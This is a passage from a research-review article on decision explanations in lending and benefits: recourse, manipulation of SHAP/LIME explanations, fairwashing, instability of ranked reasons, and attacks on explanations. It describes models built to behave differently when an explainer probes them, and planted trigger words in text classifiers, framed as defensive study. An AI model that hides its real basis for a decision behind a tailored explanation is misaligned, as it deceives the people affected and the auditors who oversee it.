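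A credit applicant faces further obstacles even when her letter lists every fact she needs to change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* identifies four assumptions behind the idea that a short list will help.

The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Someone whose letter cites low income might take a better-paid job, but this resets her length of employment, which the model may also use. If she waits for a raise instead, both increase. Similarly, in the housing case, selling the home brings in money that could keep the family's assets above the limit. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people can learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

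The second assumption is that lenders can compare changes in different features by looking at their training data. One lender's data might make another year in a job equivalent to an extra $5,000 of income, while a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard either change would be for a particular applicant.

The third is that the features matter only for this decision. An applicant may have good reasons to leave her job, such as better health insurance elsewhere. If the letter doesn't mention length of employment, she also has no warning that leaving could hurt her next application.

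The fourth is that the model is stable, that moving a feature in the right direction always helps, and that the outcome is simply yes or no. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice can expire before an applicant has finished following it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that the advice itself can cause this. If many applicants follow it, their behavior changes the data, and the retrained model may no longer approve them. Approved applicants also get different interest rates. A letter that tells an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan may not help her get a cheap one, and the lender chooses which loan the advice covers.

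A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. *The Hidden Assumptions* suggests considering a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. It also calls for research on what people do after they receive reasons.

Some of that research is more encouraging about short lists. Arunkumar V cites *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), which reports user studies where brief reason codes helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did. But each denial in those studies had a single reason, and one correct reason is most likely to be enough in such cases.

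### Ranking features by whether changing them would work

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose choosing reasons by the chance that changing a single feature would get the applicant approved:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=\text{approve}\;\big|\;x'\in R_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here x is the applicant's record, f is the model, and $R_j(x)$ is the set of records she could reach by changing feature j. This set excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and accounts for knock-on effects on other features. In one example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always gets her approved, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot choose to change it.

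The team tested lists of up to four reasons on public lending datasets. In one dataset of 5,842 home-equity applicants, using logistic regression, 41% of denied applicants could get approved by changing a single feature, 37% had to change at least two, and 22% could not get approved through any possible change. For 23% of all denied applicants, SHAP's four highest-ranked features included at least one that was enough to change alone. That is just over half of those who could be helped by a single change. LIME's lists included such a feature for 7% of all denied applicants.

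Even a responsive feature can mislead if the letter omits the direction and size of the change. In another dataset, one applicant was using 99% of her credit limits. An XGBoost model would approve her if she cut this to 66%, but not to 55%. It would approve another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, only if that income fell by at least $581. *The Hidden Assumptions* had called it unrealistic for a real credit model to reward lower income. This research model learned the pattern from public data, and a lender could prevent it by constraining the direction of each feature's effect.

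Every responsiveness score is zero for the housing family because neither change works alone. The scores are correct, but they don't show which changes to combine. Cheon and colleagues suggest adding a warning in such cases. Where no change would work, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. A US creditor could send that alert, but Regulation B would still require it to give the applicant its reasons.

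High responsiveness scores also don't identify why the lender denied the loan. In the invented loan, the woman's income added 11 points relative to the just-qualified applicant. If a much higher income would add the 32 points she lacked, income would have a positive responsiveness score even though it had counted in her favor. Listing income as a reason for denial would give her useful advice but misstate why she was denied. Lenders can use responsiveness scores to decide what advice to add to a letter, but not to choose its principal reasons.

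### Recourse and faithfulness

The case for treating recourse as part of faithfulness depends on what a letter means, which Shanklin and colleagues would judge partly by its educational purpose. If a family reasonably reads "your assets exceed the limit" as covering every obstacle to approval when there are others, the letter misleads the family about the decision.

But requiring every explanation to offer recourse would rule out some accurate ones. If citizenship alone bars someone from a benefit, no faithful explanation can offer a change that person could readily make. A housing office might also stop checking as soon as it finds that a family's assets are over the limit. A letter about the assets would then accurately describe what the office did, and the office would have to run another check before it could tell the family about the home.

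It is therefore better to treat recourse as a separate duty from faithfulness. The two overlap when a letter states or implies that its list of reasons is complete, or that fixing the listed facts will be enough to change the decision. The decision-maker can then be wrong about its own rules even if every reason it lists is true.

### How many reasons to disclose

Full disclosure can make letters long. In credit, the CFPB's advice against listing more than four reasons can clash with its ban on omitting a principal reason. If five facts each trigger an automatic denial and the creditor lists only four, an applicant who fixes the four listed will still be denied for the fifth. The four-reason limit is guidance about what helps applicants, so it is a weak reason to omit a fact that would lead to another denial.

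Asking a language model for a full list also reduces accuracy. When asked for every rule, the small open models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11 models, a larger share of those facts belonged to no sufficient reason. An agency that can compute the reasons from its own rules can avoid most of these extra facts. It could instead give only the smallest change that would change the decision, which shortens the letter but may hide grounds the person wants to dispute.

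An intruder can also learn more about a system's defenses from a complete list of reasons for an access denial, and *The Hidden Assumptions* warns that enough explanations could let someone reconstruct a lender's model. These concerns matter much less for public benefits, where the eligibility rules are already published. Arunkumar V recommends that benefit agencies name every reason, or at least tell the applicant that more than one applies. Even the shorter warning would give the family in the housing example reason to ask about other grounds for denial before spending down its savings.

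## How a decision-maker can shape the stated reasons

A lender that can list only a few reasons must choose which to give, and it may prefer some to others. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, naming it might lead a regulator to ask whether the car's age is a proxy for income or race. A lender that wants to leave the car's age out of the letter has four broad ways to do so without inventing a reason.

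| What the lender does | What is still true | What is false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an explanation method for the reasons it produces | Every attribution is correct for that method | The impression that the lender had no say in the ranking |
| Encodes or groups features so that a sensitive one ranks lower | The arithmetic is correct for the features in that form | The apparent importance of the sensitive feature |
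| Deploys a model that behaves differently on the inputs an explainer uses | The attributions fit the model's output on those inputs | The claim that they show how the model treats real applicants |
| Explains a different model | The explanation fits the other model | The claim that it describes the model that made the decision |

### Choosing among defensible explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the law should not rely on after-the-fact explanations when the people giving and receiving them have conflicting interests. One reason they give is that a bank that refuses a loan gains by giving an explanation that is hard to contest, since the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal. When engineers debug their own model, by contrast, the people who produce and read the explanation want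 the same thing. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* likewise observes that most research on explanations has assumed a collaborative setting.

Repeated dealings might keep the bank honest, because a reader who catches one false explanation will distrust the next. Bordt and colleagues doubt that this works for a one-off decision, or when the applicant cannot test the explanation.

They next argue that a complex model has no single true reason for its decision. An analyst can measure the model's slope near the applicant, her distance from a reference group, or the smallest change that would get her approved. Each is a fact about the model, and mathematics doesn't determine which one counts as the reason.

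The bank can therefore choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show on small public datasets how much these choices matter. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant in a German loan dataset. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under a model built from decision trees also worked under logistic regression. On medical data, a linear model and a set of decision trees agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

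The reference data can matter just as much. Bordt and colleagues constructed a dataset with two groups, which could stand for men and women. Comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. A lender could use this to hide its model's reliance on sex. If it compared a woman only with other women, her sex would get an attribution of zero however much the model relied on it.

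Finally, an outsider can use tests to rule out a method whose output has nothing to do with the model, but has no standard for rejecting the bank's choice between two reasonable methods. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it, and that an examiner who can run the model should test its decisions directly.

The argument fits US credit law well because Regulation B does not prescribe a single method for selecting reasons, as Shanklin and colleagues note. But the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and none of the common faithfulness tests favors an explanation that cites a fact the model ignores. A lender using a scorecard has less freedom, since its main remaining choice is the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models that people can read directly, although they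 knew of no study that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

### How much a lender gains by choosing

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) reports the results of ten counterfactual programs for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Nine found a counterfactual, and no two were the same. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while another changed only the applicant's other investments.

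Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can make any feature appear in an explanation by switching programs. For this applicant, that is true only because one program changed all 14 features. None of the others changed the applicant's sex, for example. A lender that wanted a short, believable letter would have had far fewer options, although it could still have chosen whether to cite the bank account or the investments.

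Goethals and colleagues describe providers that make such a choice not only to hide bias but also to steer people toward profitable products or discourage applicants they do not want. A lender could tell favored applicants to ask for a slightly smaller loan and tell others to double their income. Each letter would be correct, so the unequal treatment would show up only when someone compared many letters.

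A lender gains more if it can choose a different explanation method for each applicant. Suppose it has five defensible methods, and each lists the age of the car for 80% of declined applicants with old cars. If the lender uses one method for everyone, 80% of these applicants learn that the car counted against them. If it runs all five methods on each applicant, and the methods differ independently, all five list the car in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of cases. The lender could then leave the car out of the other 67% of letters. The results of real methods are correlated, so the actual gain would be smaller.

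Goethals and colleagues point out that a lender may attract attention by changing the type of explanation from one applicant to the next, but that changing a setting within one method is less conspicuous. As a short-term remedy, they want regulators to require lenders to disclose the method and its settings, which would make it harder to keep changing them.

A lender can also choose a model because of the explanation it produces. *X Hacking* (2024) describes an experiment with software that automatically trains many models on the same data. Several of the models were more accurate than the starting model but reversed the apparent direction of one feature's effect. Such a search can fail because the apparent effects of some features are hard to change, and finding a suitable model may take too long.

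If the lender deploys the model it finds, the explanation may be entirely faithful. The choice may even be welcome if the new model actually relies less on a suspect feature. The explanation becomes misleading if the lender presents it as a discovery about borrowers and omits the equally accurate models that supported the opposite conclusion.

### Changing how a feature is represented

An analyst can record age in years or in bands, and race as two categories or eight. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much these routine choices affect SHAP explanations. They used XGBoost models, as in the FinRegLab study, and census survey records from Virginia. The records covered 46,144 people for predicting incomes above $50,000 and 25,524 for predicting public health insurance coverage.

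Hwang and colleagues changed one person's explanation without changing the model or the SHAP program. With age recorded in years, the person's age had an attribution of 0.99, the largest of any feature. They then divided ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its band. The attribution fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth. If this had been a loan denial, a letter listing the top four reasons would no longer have mentioned age. Both attributions were calculated correctly, but the second was calculated for a slightly different age.

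The team also searched for groupings that would push age or race down the ranking. They checked the results by measuring fidelity, which they define as the share of people whose attributions still add up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction.

| Grouping | Fidelity, income data | Fidelity, insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| Age in two bands | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age in seven bands | 94.6% | 97.4% |
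| White with Black, Asian with other | 98.1% | 98.0% |

On the insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category reduced the importance of race to almost zero. Once the explainer's input no longer distinguishes the two groups, the attributions cannot show a difference in how the model treats them.

High fidelity scores don't rule out manipulation, because the measure depends only on the total of the attributions. An explanation could move the whole effect of age to education and still score 100%. The lower scores do show a practical limit on this manipulation. At 88.6%, the attributions for about one person in nine add up to the opposite prediction, and a lender that checked its letters would probably notice.

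In separate tests, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each way of encoding age. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, and when it had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. The income data had only eight features, but the ranking had more than 20 places because the software had split the categorical features into many yes-or-no columns. These larger shifts are weaker evidence of distortion, since a model trained on coarse age bands may truly rely less on age. The same doubt applies to the search for misleading groupings, because Hwang and colleagues describe the model as fixed in those tests but elsewhere describe training it on the regrouped data.

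A US lender would not normally feed race into a credit model, so the race result applies only indirectly. The same arithmetic would apply to a postcode, an occupation or the age of a car, although the study did not test these. An auditor who receives only the prepared data cannot see how a feature would have ranked in its original form.

### Explanations that do not describe the real decisions

SHAP and LIME run a model on altered records, many of which no real applicant could submit. The model can treat these records differently from those of real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can decide real cases only by race or sex while both methods usually rank a harmless-looking feature first.

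A second weakness is that nothing in an explanation ties it to the deployed model. A lender can present a simple set of rules as a summary of its complex model, and a reader cannot tell from the rules whether they match the lender's decisions. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) reports a list of rules that agreed with an unfair income model for 91% of people but showed less than half of the model's gap between men and women.

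The rules can therefore agree with the model about most people and still give a misleading picture of its fairness. The original gap was 13 percentage points, and the rules and the model disagreed on 9% of people. If those disagreements mostly favor one group, they are enough to remove much of the gap.

Aïvodji and colleagues define fairwashing as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Any of the four kinds of manipulation can serve that purpose. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, regard fairwashing as a risk built into all after-the-fact explanation and argue that such methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Their argument is about clearing a model of suspicion, and an explanation that lists a protected characteristic can still give a regulator good reason to investigate.

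### Access, intent and honest convenience

The four kinds of manipulation require different levels of control, and all of them have an innocent counterpart.

| Manipulation | What the lender must control | How the same effect can arise innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a method | The explanation software | A developer keeps the default settings |
| Changing the encoding | The data that goes into the explainer | An analyst groups ages to make a report readable |
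| A model that behaves differently under explanation | The model itself | The model's training data included nothing like the explainer's records |
| Explaining another model | A second model and what the reader sees | The lender updates its model but not its explanation software |

A lender that buys its model from a vendor may be unable to alter the model, but it can usually choose settings and reference data. The vendor has much more control and may want its product to look easy to justify to regulators.

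Building a model to deceive explainers takes deliberate engineering, and the code could later serve as evidence. A lender can also shape the stated reasons by choosing an explanation method, which needs no special code and which the lender may not even recognize as manipulation. Suppose a developer tries three settings, and one ranks the age of the car as the top reason. The developer thinks this looks like a glitch and keeps a setting that ranks late payments first. The letters are the same as if the lender had meant to hide the car's age. Such choices are probably common, given that half of the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' survey who had encountered disagreements between explanations resolved them with personal rules of thumb.

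A decision-maker can also explain the wrong model without intending to deceive. For example, a lender might copy the key factors behind a credit bureau's score into its adverse action notice, even though it used its own model to make the decision.

### A documented case without a model

In the clearest documented case of a regulated lender giving deliberately false reasons, the reasons came from employees rather than attribution software. In November 2023, the CFPB ordered Citi to pay $25.9 million, a $24.5 million penalty plus $1.4 million for the people harmed, for discriminating against credit card applicants whom the bank identified as Armenian American. The agency found that Citi singled out applicants by surname between 2015 and 2021 and that employees gave false reasons for the denials. Supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. American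 Banker's *Citi will pay $26M to settle CFPB claims of bias* reports that staff looked for surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan" and that Citi settled without admitting wrongdoing.

*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call* explains that some of these applicants fully met the bank's criteria. Citi still had to give them reasons under the notice requirement, so it made some up. The consent order, CFPB (2023), covers applications that employees in Citi's retail card unit assessed by hand.

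The case shows that a large, supervised bank can send false reasons for years, but not how often lenders manipulate software. No public enforcement case appears to involve a lender or benefits agency that deliberately gamed its attributions. This is weak evidence of good behavior, because a regulator would need access to the model to find most such cases. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021) later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations can also fit people outside the group they were built to explain, and even other models. The researchers expect this to make detection difficult.

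Software could also make concealment easier than it was at Citi, where employees had to invent reasons they knew were false. A lender with a biased model could use an explanation method that hides the bias, and its staff could mail the reasons the software computed without knowingly lying.

### Who would be liable

Under Regulation B, a creditor can break the notice rule even if the denial was lawful. The clearest violations would be explaining a model other than the one that made the decision, or reporting how a model behaves only on artificial records. In both cases, the notice could omit a principal reason for the decision or name a factor that played no part in it.

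Changing the encoding is harder to judge. The lender could argue that age was not a principal reason because its calculation ranked age fifth. A regulator could reply that the calculation used an altered age that the model did not use to make the decision. This reply works only if the lender changed the data after training the model. If the lender trained and ran the model on age bands, the explanation uses the same input as the decision.

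A lender can most safely shape its stated reasons by choosing which explanation method to use. To challenge a missing factor, a regulator would first have to prove that it was a principal reason, and defensible methods give different answers about which factors were principal reasons.

Intent can still matter, because section 1002.16 of Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors in a notice, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that happen despite reasonable precautions. If a fault sent out explanations from last year's model, the lender might be excused, but it would have to correct the error after discovering it. A lender that deliberately chose a flattering explanation method would not be excused.

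For private creditors, the same section caps punitive damages at $10,000 in an individual lawsuit and at $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less, in a class action. An applicant can also recover actual damages, but she may struggle to prove that a misleading reason cost her money. Regulators can impose much larger penalties, as they did on Citi. That case also involved intentional discrimination, so it does not show how large the penalty would be for false notices alone.

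Evidence of concealment could also help prove discrimination. Under the 2026 rule, a claim that a lender used a neutral factor as a proxy depends on intent, and an internal message about keeping that factor out of the letters could help show that intent.

Motive matters less in European law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company had to explain any difference between the score it sent the customer and the profile it actually used, whether or not it meant to mislead her.

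## How changes to the input alter the top-ranked reasons

Even if a lender never adjusts its explanation method to favor certain reasons, small differences between applicants' records can change which reasons reach the letter. Top-k stability measures how much of a reason list survives a change to the input that leaves the decision the same:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ stability}=\frac{|\,T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')\,|}{k}$$

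Here x is the original record, x′ is the changed record, and $T_k$ is the set of k features with the largest attributions. A top-k stability of 1 means that the explanation method gives the same top k reasons for both records. Krishna and colleagues' feature agreement uses the same arithmetic to compare two methods on one record.

For example, suppose a letter lists the two reasons with the highest attributions. Late payments have an attribution of 0.90, card use has 0.62 and time in current job has 0.60, so the letter lists late payments and card use. A small change to the record then lowers the attribution for card use to 0.609 and raises the one for time in current job to 0.611. This relative shift of 0.022 exceeds the original gap of 0.02, so time in current job replaces card use. Stability falls to 0.5, although each of these two attributions changed by less than 2%.

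### The gap at the end of the list

Whether the list changes depends on the gap between the last reason listed and the first one left out. Another applicant might have attributions of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05. Her second reason is half as large as card use in the first example, but it is much harder to displace, because the third reason would have to gain more than 0.25 relative to it.

The gap also determines how far a record can move before the list changes. If no attribution can change faster than a rate L, the list stays the same as long as

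$$\text{distance moved}<\frac{\text{gap}}{2L}$$

*DePICT* (2026) proves this rule for ranked scores in another application. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, where the listed feature's attribution falls as fast as possible while an unlisted feature's rises as fast as possible. If one percentage point of card use can move any attribution by at most 0.002, and the gap is 0.02, the list cannot change until card use has changed by five points. *MCIR* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to estimation error and shows that two features can swap places only if their true scores differ by at most twice the error.

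A Regulation B notice need not rank its reasons, so only the gap between the last reason listed and the first one omitted matters. The FCRA's key factors must appear in order of effect, so a small gap anywhere among them can change what the applicant reads. Under Regulation B, a lender can partly avoid the problem by listing both reasons when two are almost tied for last place.

### Why reasons can change when the score does not

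In a linear model, each feature has the same slope for every applicant, but in a curved model the slopes change from one applicant to the next. Suppose a risk score is card use multiplied by the shortness of the credit history, with both on a scale where 1 is typical. One applicant has 1.05 for card use and 0.95 for shortness of history, and another has the reverse. Both score 0.9975. But each feature's slope equals the other feature's value, so a method based on slopes ranks short history first for the first applicant and card use first for the second.

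Shapley values computed with a baseline of zero would not flip here, because they split the product equally between the two features. In other models, Shapley values can still change abruptly.

Researchers first showed in image models how much a change to the input can alter an explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The network gave each photograph the same label, but the explanation highlighted different parts of it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to produce explanations they had chosen in advance. For instance, they altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a cat picture, while the network's output stayed almost constant.

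Dombrowski and colleagues also proved that a gradient-based explanation changes by at most the network's maximum curvature times the distance the input moves along a surface of equal output. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks, where the curvature has no limit, so the explanation can change abruptly when the input crosses a kink.

These attackers knew the network's internals and could adjust thousands of pixels. A loan application has far fewer features, and many of them are whole numbers that the lender can verify. The image results therefore suggest that credit explanations may be vulnerable, but they don't measure how vulnerable.

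### Similar records, different reasons

Recent work on tabular data gives a better idea of ordinary instability. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) made small changes to records of network traffic and compared the five highest-ranked features before and after. The typical list did not change for a single decision tree or for a random forest, which averages many trees. For XGBoost, which several of the credit studies used, the median overlap was 0.667. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so at least half of the XGBoost comparisons replaced one or more of the five features.

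Part of the variation can come from the software, because some versions of SHAP and LIME draw random samples and can give the same record different attributions each time. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on 50 records from each of four datasets to measure how far down the ranking the features' scores remained clearly separate. With a random forest, SHAP's ranking was reliable to at least the same depth as LIME's for 74% to 100% of records, depending on the dataset. In tests on artificial data, packing more features into the same range of importance shortened the reliable part of the ranking.

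Suppose each attribution in the opening example varies independently between runs of the software, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Time in the job would then outrank card use in about a quarter of runs, even though nothing about the applicant had changed. The lender can reduce this noise by drawing more samples. Fixing the random seed makes the letter reproducible, but only by reusing the same samples each time.

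For text models, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the flip rate, which is how often a small edit changes the most important word (the case where k = 1).

An explanation method can score low on any of these measures without being at fault. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's output, so a low score can result from the network's own instability. Faithful reasons sometimes have to change abruptly, as when two similar applicants incur the same penalty for different problems.

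### Training for a stable list

A lender can instead train a model whose reasons change less. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, showed that whether two features keep their order depends on the gap between their importance scores and on the model's curvature. Their training method, R2ET, rewards wider gaps between the top k features and the rest, and penalizes curvature.

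They then attacked each network by changing its inputs to push top features out of the list without greatly changing the prediction. The table shows the average share of the top eight features that stayed in the list for three datasets, which cover census incomes, bank marketing and criminal defendants.

| Training | Incomes | Bank marketing | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
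| Penalty on estimated curvature only | 87.1% | 78.4% | 82.6% |
| Reward for wider gaps only | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| Both | 92.1% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
| Smooth units in place of kinked ones | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

Penalizing curvature did not help on any of the three tables, while widening the gaps helped on all of them. Building the network from smooth units did about as well on these tables as Chen and colleagues' best variants, so their conclusion that methods which only smooth the network are unreliable is too harsh here. The smooth units did much worse on some of the image and graph data.

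The method makes a stable list more likely but does not guarantee one for any particular applicant. It also requires the lender to retrain its model. Chen and colleagues tested it on neural networks with slope-based explanations, not on XGBoost with SHAP. Still, the reasons can be faithful to the retrained model. Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy has a more serious drawback for a lender, because it computes the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network and so describes that copy instead of the original network that makes the decision.

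Certified methods prove that part of an explanation will hold for every input change up to a stated size. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies whether individual pixels stay among the most important and abstains where it cannot. For most explanation methods, it certifies fewer pixels as the permitted change grows.

Other certificates cover the prediction instead of the top-k list. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) certifies that adding features to those in the explanation does not change the prediction. A stronger guarantee requires dropping more features during smoothing, which lowers accuracy. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes the field of certified explanations as still emerging. A lender could not yet use a method from this work to certify the three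 reasons in a denial letter.

### Gaming and improvement

An applicant who changes her record to get approved, by contrast, wants the decision to change. The lender cares whether she has also become more likely to repay, which would be improvement, or has only changed her record, which would be gaming.

Suppose the woman in the invented loan owes $8,200 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, which gives her the 82% in her letter. She can reach the just-qualified applicant's 45% by paying off $3,700 or by persuading her card companies to raise her combined limit to about $18,200. If the model uses only the ratio, both changes earn her the same 14 points. The repayment reduces her debt, so it is probably an improvement. The higher limits leave her debt unchanged, although they might give her some protection in an emergency.

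Correcting an error differs from both gaming and improvement. If a late payment on an applicant's record belongs to someone else, removing it raises her score without changing her behavior, but the score then describes her more accurately.

Neither an attribution nor a reason list distinguishes these cases. "Share of card limits in use" identifies the number she needs to change, but the calculation doesn't favor the route that lowers her risk. The lender can make gaming harder by scoring the debt itself or by averaging card use over several months. If many applicants raise their limits instead of repaying, low card use will predict repayment less well, and a retrained model may give less credit to people who did pay down their debts.

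Experiments show that altered inputs can make a credit model worse at predicting default. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) changed the inputs to a neural network that predicts default and lowered its AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar describes customers who game scorecards as natural attackers of this kind. The simulated attacker, however, knew the network's internals and tried to cause errors in general, whereas an applicant has a decision letter and wants one approval. The experiment did not observe any applicants, so it is not evidence of how they behave.

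### Pointing a reviewer at the wrong signal

A fraudster may want to change the reasons without changing the decision. At a bank like OCBC, analysts read red flags based on the largest attributions. Someone moving stolen money who expects an alert might add a burst of foreign purchases, hoping that travel spending will top the list and the analyst will clear the account as a tourist's.

The closest evidence that this could work on tabular data is an attack by Chen and colleagues, which displaced 12% to 17% of the top eight features on their ordinary networks while keeping the predictions similar. The attacker had full knowledge of the network, whereas a real fraudster could control the size and timing of payments but not features such as the age of an account. No analyst took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a changed list would lead anyone to dismiss a true alert.

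Attacks that aim at the prediction can also change the explanation. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) found that attacks on network-security models changed which features SHAP ranked highest. Baviskar suggests using such shifts as an early warning, because explanations often changed before accuracy fell much, but gives no figures for the SHAP changes. The warning would also be harder to use in practice, because the experiment compared each altered record with its clean original, and a bank receives only the altered one.

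A fraudster may instead try to get a false decision while keeping the explanation normal, so that it doesn't reveal what changed. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) presents a defense for models that classify text by majority vote. Such a model reads many random subsets of the words and produces one vote from each. The defense bases a word's importance on how often the subsets containing it produce a vote for the winning label.

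An attacker can reverse the decision only by changing the votes of subsets that contain an altered word, so the altered words tend to gain importance. Wang and Jia use this to prove a minimum number of altered words that must appear in the top list whenever an attack of limited size changes the decision. The guarantee improves with a longer list and weakens as the attacker changes more words.

Wang and Jia also planted trigger words in film reviews and checked the five highest-ranked words. Their method found 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favors their method because, to save computing time, they computed the Shapley values for the underlying model instead of the majority vote. The defense applies only to this kind of voting model, which ran 1,000 times per text in these tests and 10,000 times for the certificates. Wang and Jia did not test the defense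 on transactions.

### What an explanation gives away

Explanations can also reveal information about a model's training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in that data. For a fraud model, a successful attack could reveal that a transaction passed through a certain bank, but it would not show a fraudster how to avoid detection.

*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, August 2026) tested this attack on explanations from XGBoost fraud models. The test used 10,000 transactions, half of them fraudulent, from the same public collection that Uddin and Aziz had studied. The attacker was another model, which used the SHAP values for all 40 features to predict whether each transaction had been in the training data. Random guessing would be right half the time.

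They compared one central model with a combination of three models, simulating three banks that each trained on their own customers and shared only the results. They then added random noise either to the combined model's SHAP values or to the model itself. AUPRC measures how well a model finds fraud without raising false alarms, and here 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Setup | Attacker's accuracy | Top ten features kept | Rank correlation | AUPRC |
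|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model | 61.67% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.901 |
| Three models combined | 51.58% | 100% | 0.980 | 0.899 |
| Combined, noise in the SHAP values | 49.75% | 80% | 0.793 | 0.899 |
| Combined, noise in the model | 49.92% | 70% | 0.762 | 0.504 |

Gul and Homayounvala conclude that adding noise to the SHAP values closes the leak with modest harm, while adding noise to the model makes the model useless. Their results support the second conclusion well, but not the first. They tested the attacker on 1,200 explanations, so an attacker who only guessed would often score a point or two above or below 50%. The 51.58% for the combined model is within that range, so the results do not show that the combined model still had a leak to fix, yet the noise removed two of the top ten features. They did not add noise to the explanations of the central model, which had the clear leak.

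The noise may also alter an individual explanation much more than the 80% figure suggests. Gul and Homayounvala first shrank each set of SHAP values so that no value could exceed 0.8. Their description implies that the noise then moved each of the 40 values by about 0.67 on average. Noise that large would make the top reasons for a single transaction mostly random. Since the figure is exactly 80%, they seem to have compared one overall ranking, in which noise from many transactions averages out.

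They trained the models in a way that encouraged memorization, which makes leaks easier to find, and reported one run with a fixed random seed. With an earlier version of the noise procedure, attacker accuracy ranged from about 20% to 52% across runs. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the noise.

The result is weak evidence about denial letters, because the attacker saw 40 exact numbers for every transaction, while an applicant gets a few reasons with no numbers. Adding noise would also be the wrong remedy for a US lender, because a reason included in the letter by chance would not accurately describe what the model scored.

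### Full reasons and evasion

A stated reason can help an honest person correct a mistake, but it can also help a dishonest person avoid detection. The risk depends on what someone has to do to remove the reason. A loan applicant can remove "late payments" from the lender's future letters only by paying on time, so the lender loses nothing by telling her. But a money launderer who learns that he was flagged for "a sudden spike in inflows" can spread the same deposits over several weeks and keep laundering money.

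Gaming is also easier for someone who can collect many explanations. An applicant usually receives one letter, but a fraud ring with 100 accounts could compare 100 explanations to learn which patterns raise an alert.

A bank can respond by giving vaguer reasons, or by giving the full list to its analysts and little to the customer. Either choice also makes it harder for honest customers to explain themselves. A customer whose account the bank froze after she sold her house could explain the spike in deposits at once if she knew it was the reason. If the bank tells her only that it found "unusual activity", she has to guess what to explain.

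US consumer credit law largely puts disclosure ahead of preventing gaming. A lender worried about gaming has to change the features it scores, because it can't leave a principal reason out of the letter. Banks can keep more reasons secret in fraud detection, since Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may not cover it. A bank that withholds reasons can limit the harm by keeping the full list for an independent reviewer and letting the customer submit evidence about the blocked payment.

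## What an outsider can check

Whether an outsider can catch a false reason depends on how much access they have. An applicant usually has one letter, while a consumer group may collect many. A regulator may be able to run the model or inspect its code and data. A lender that wants to keep its model secret could instead supply a cryptographic proof of how it computed the reasons.

### One explanation

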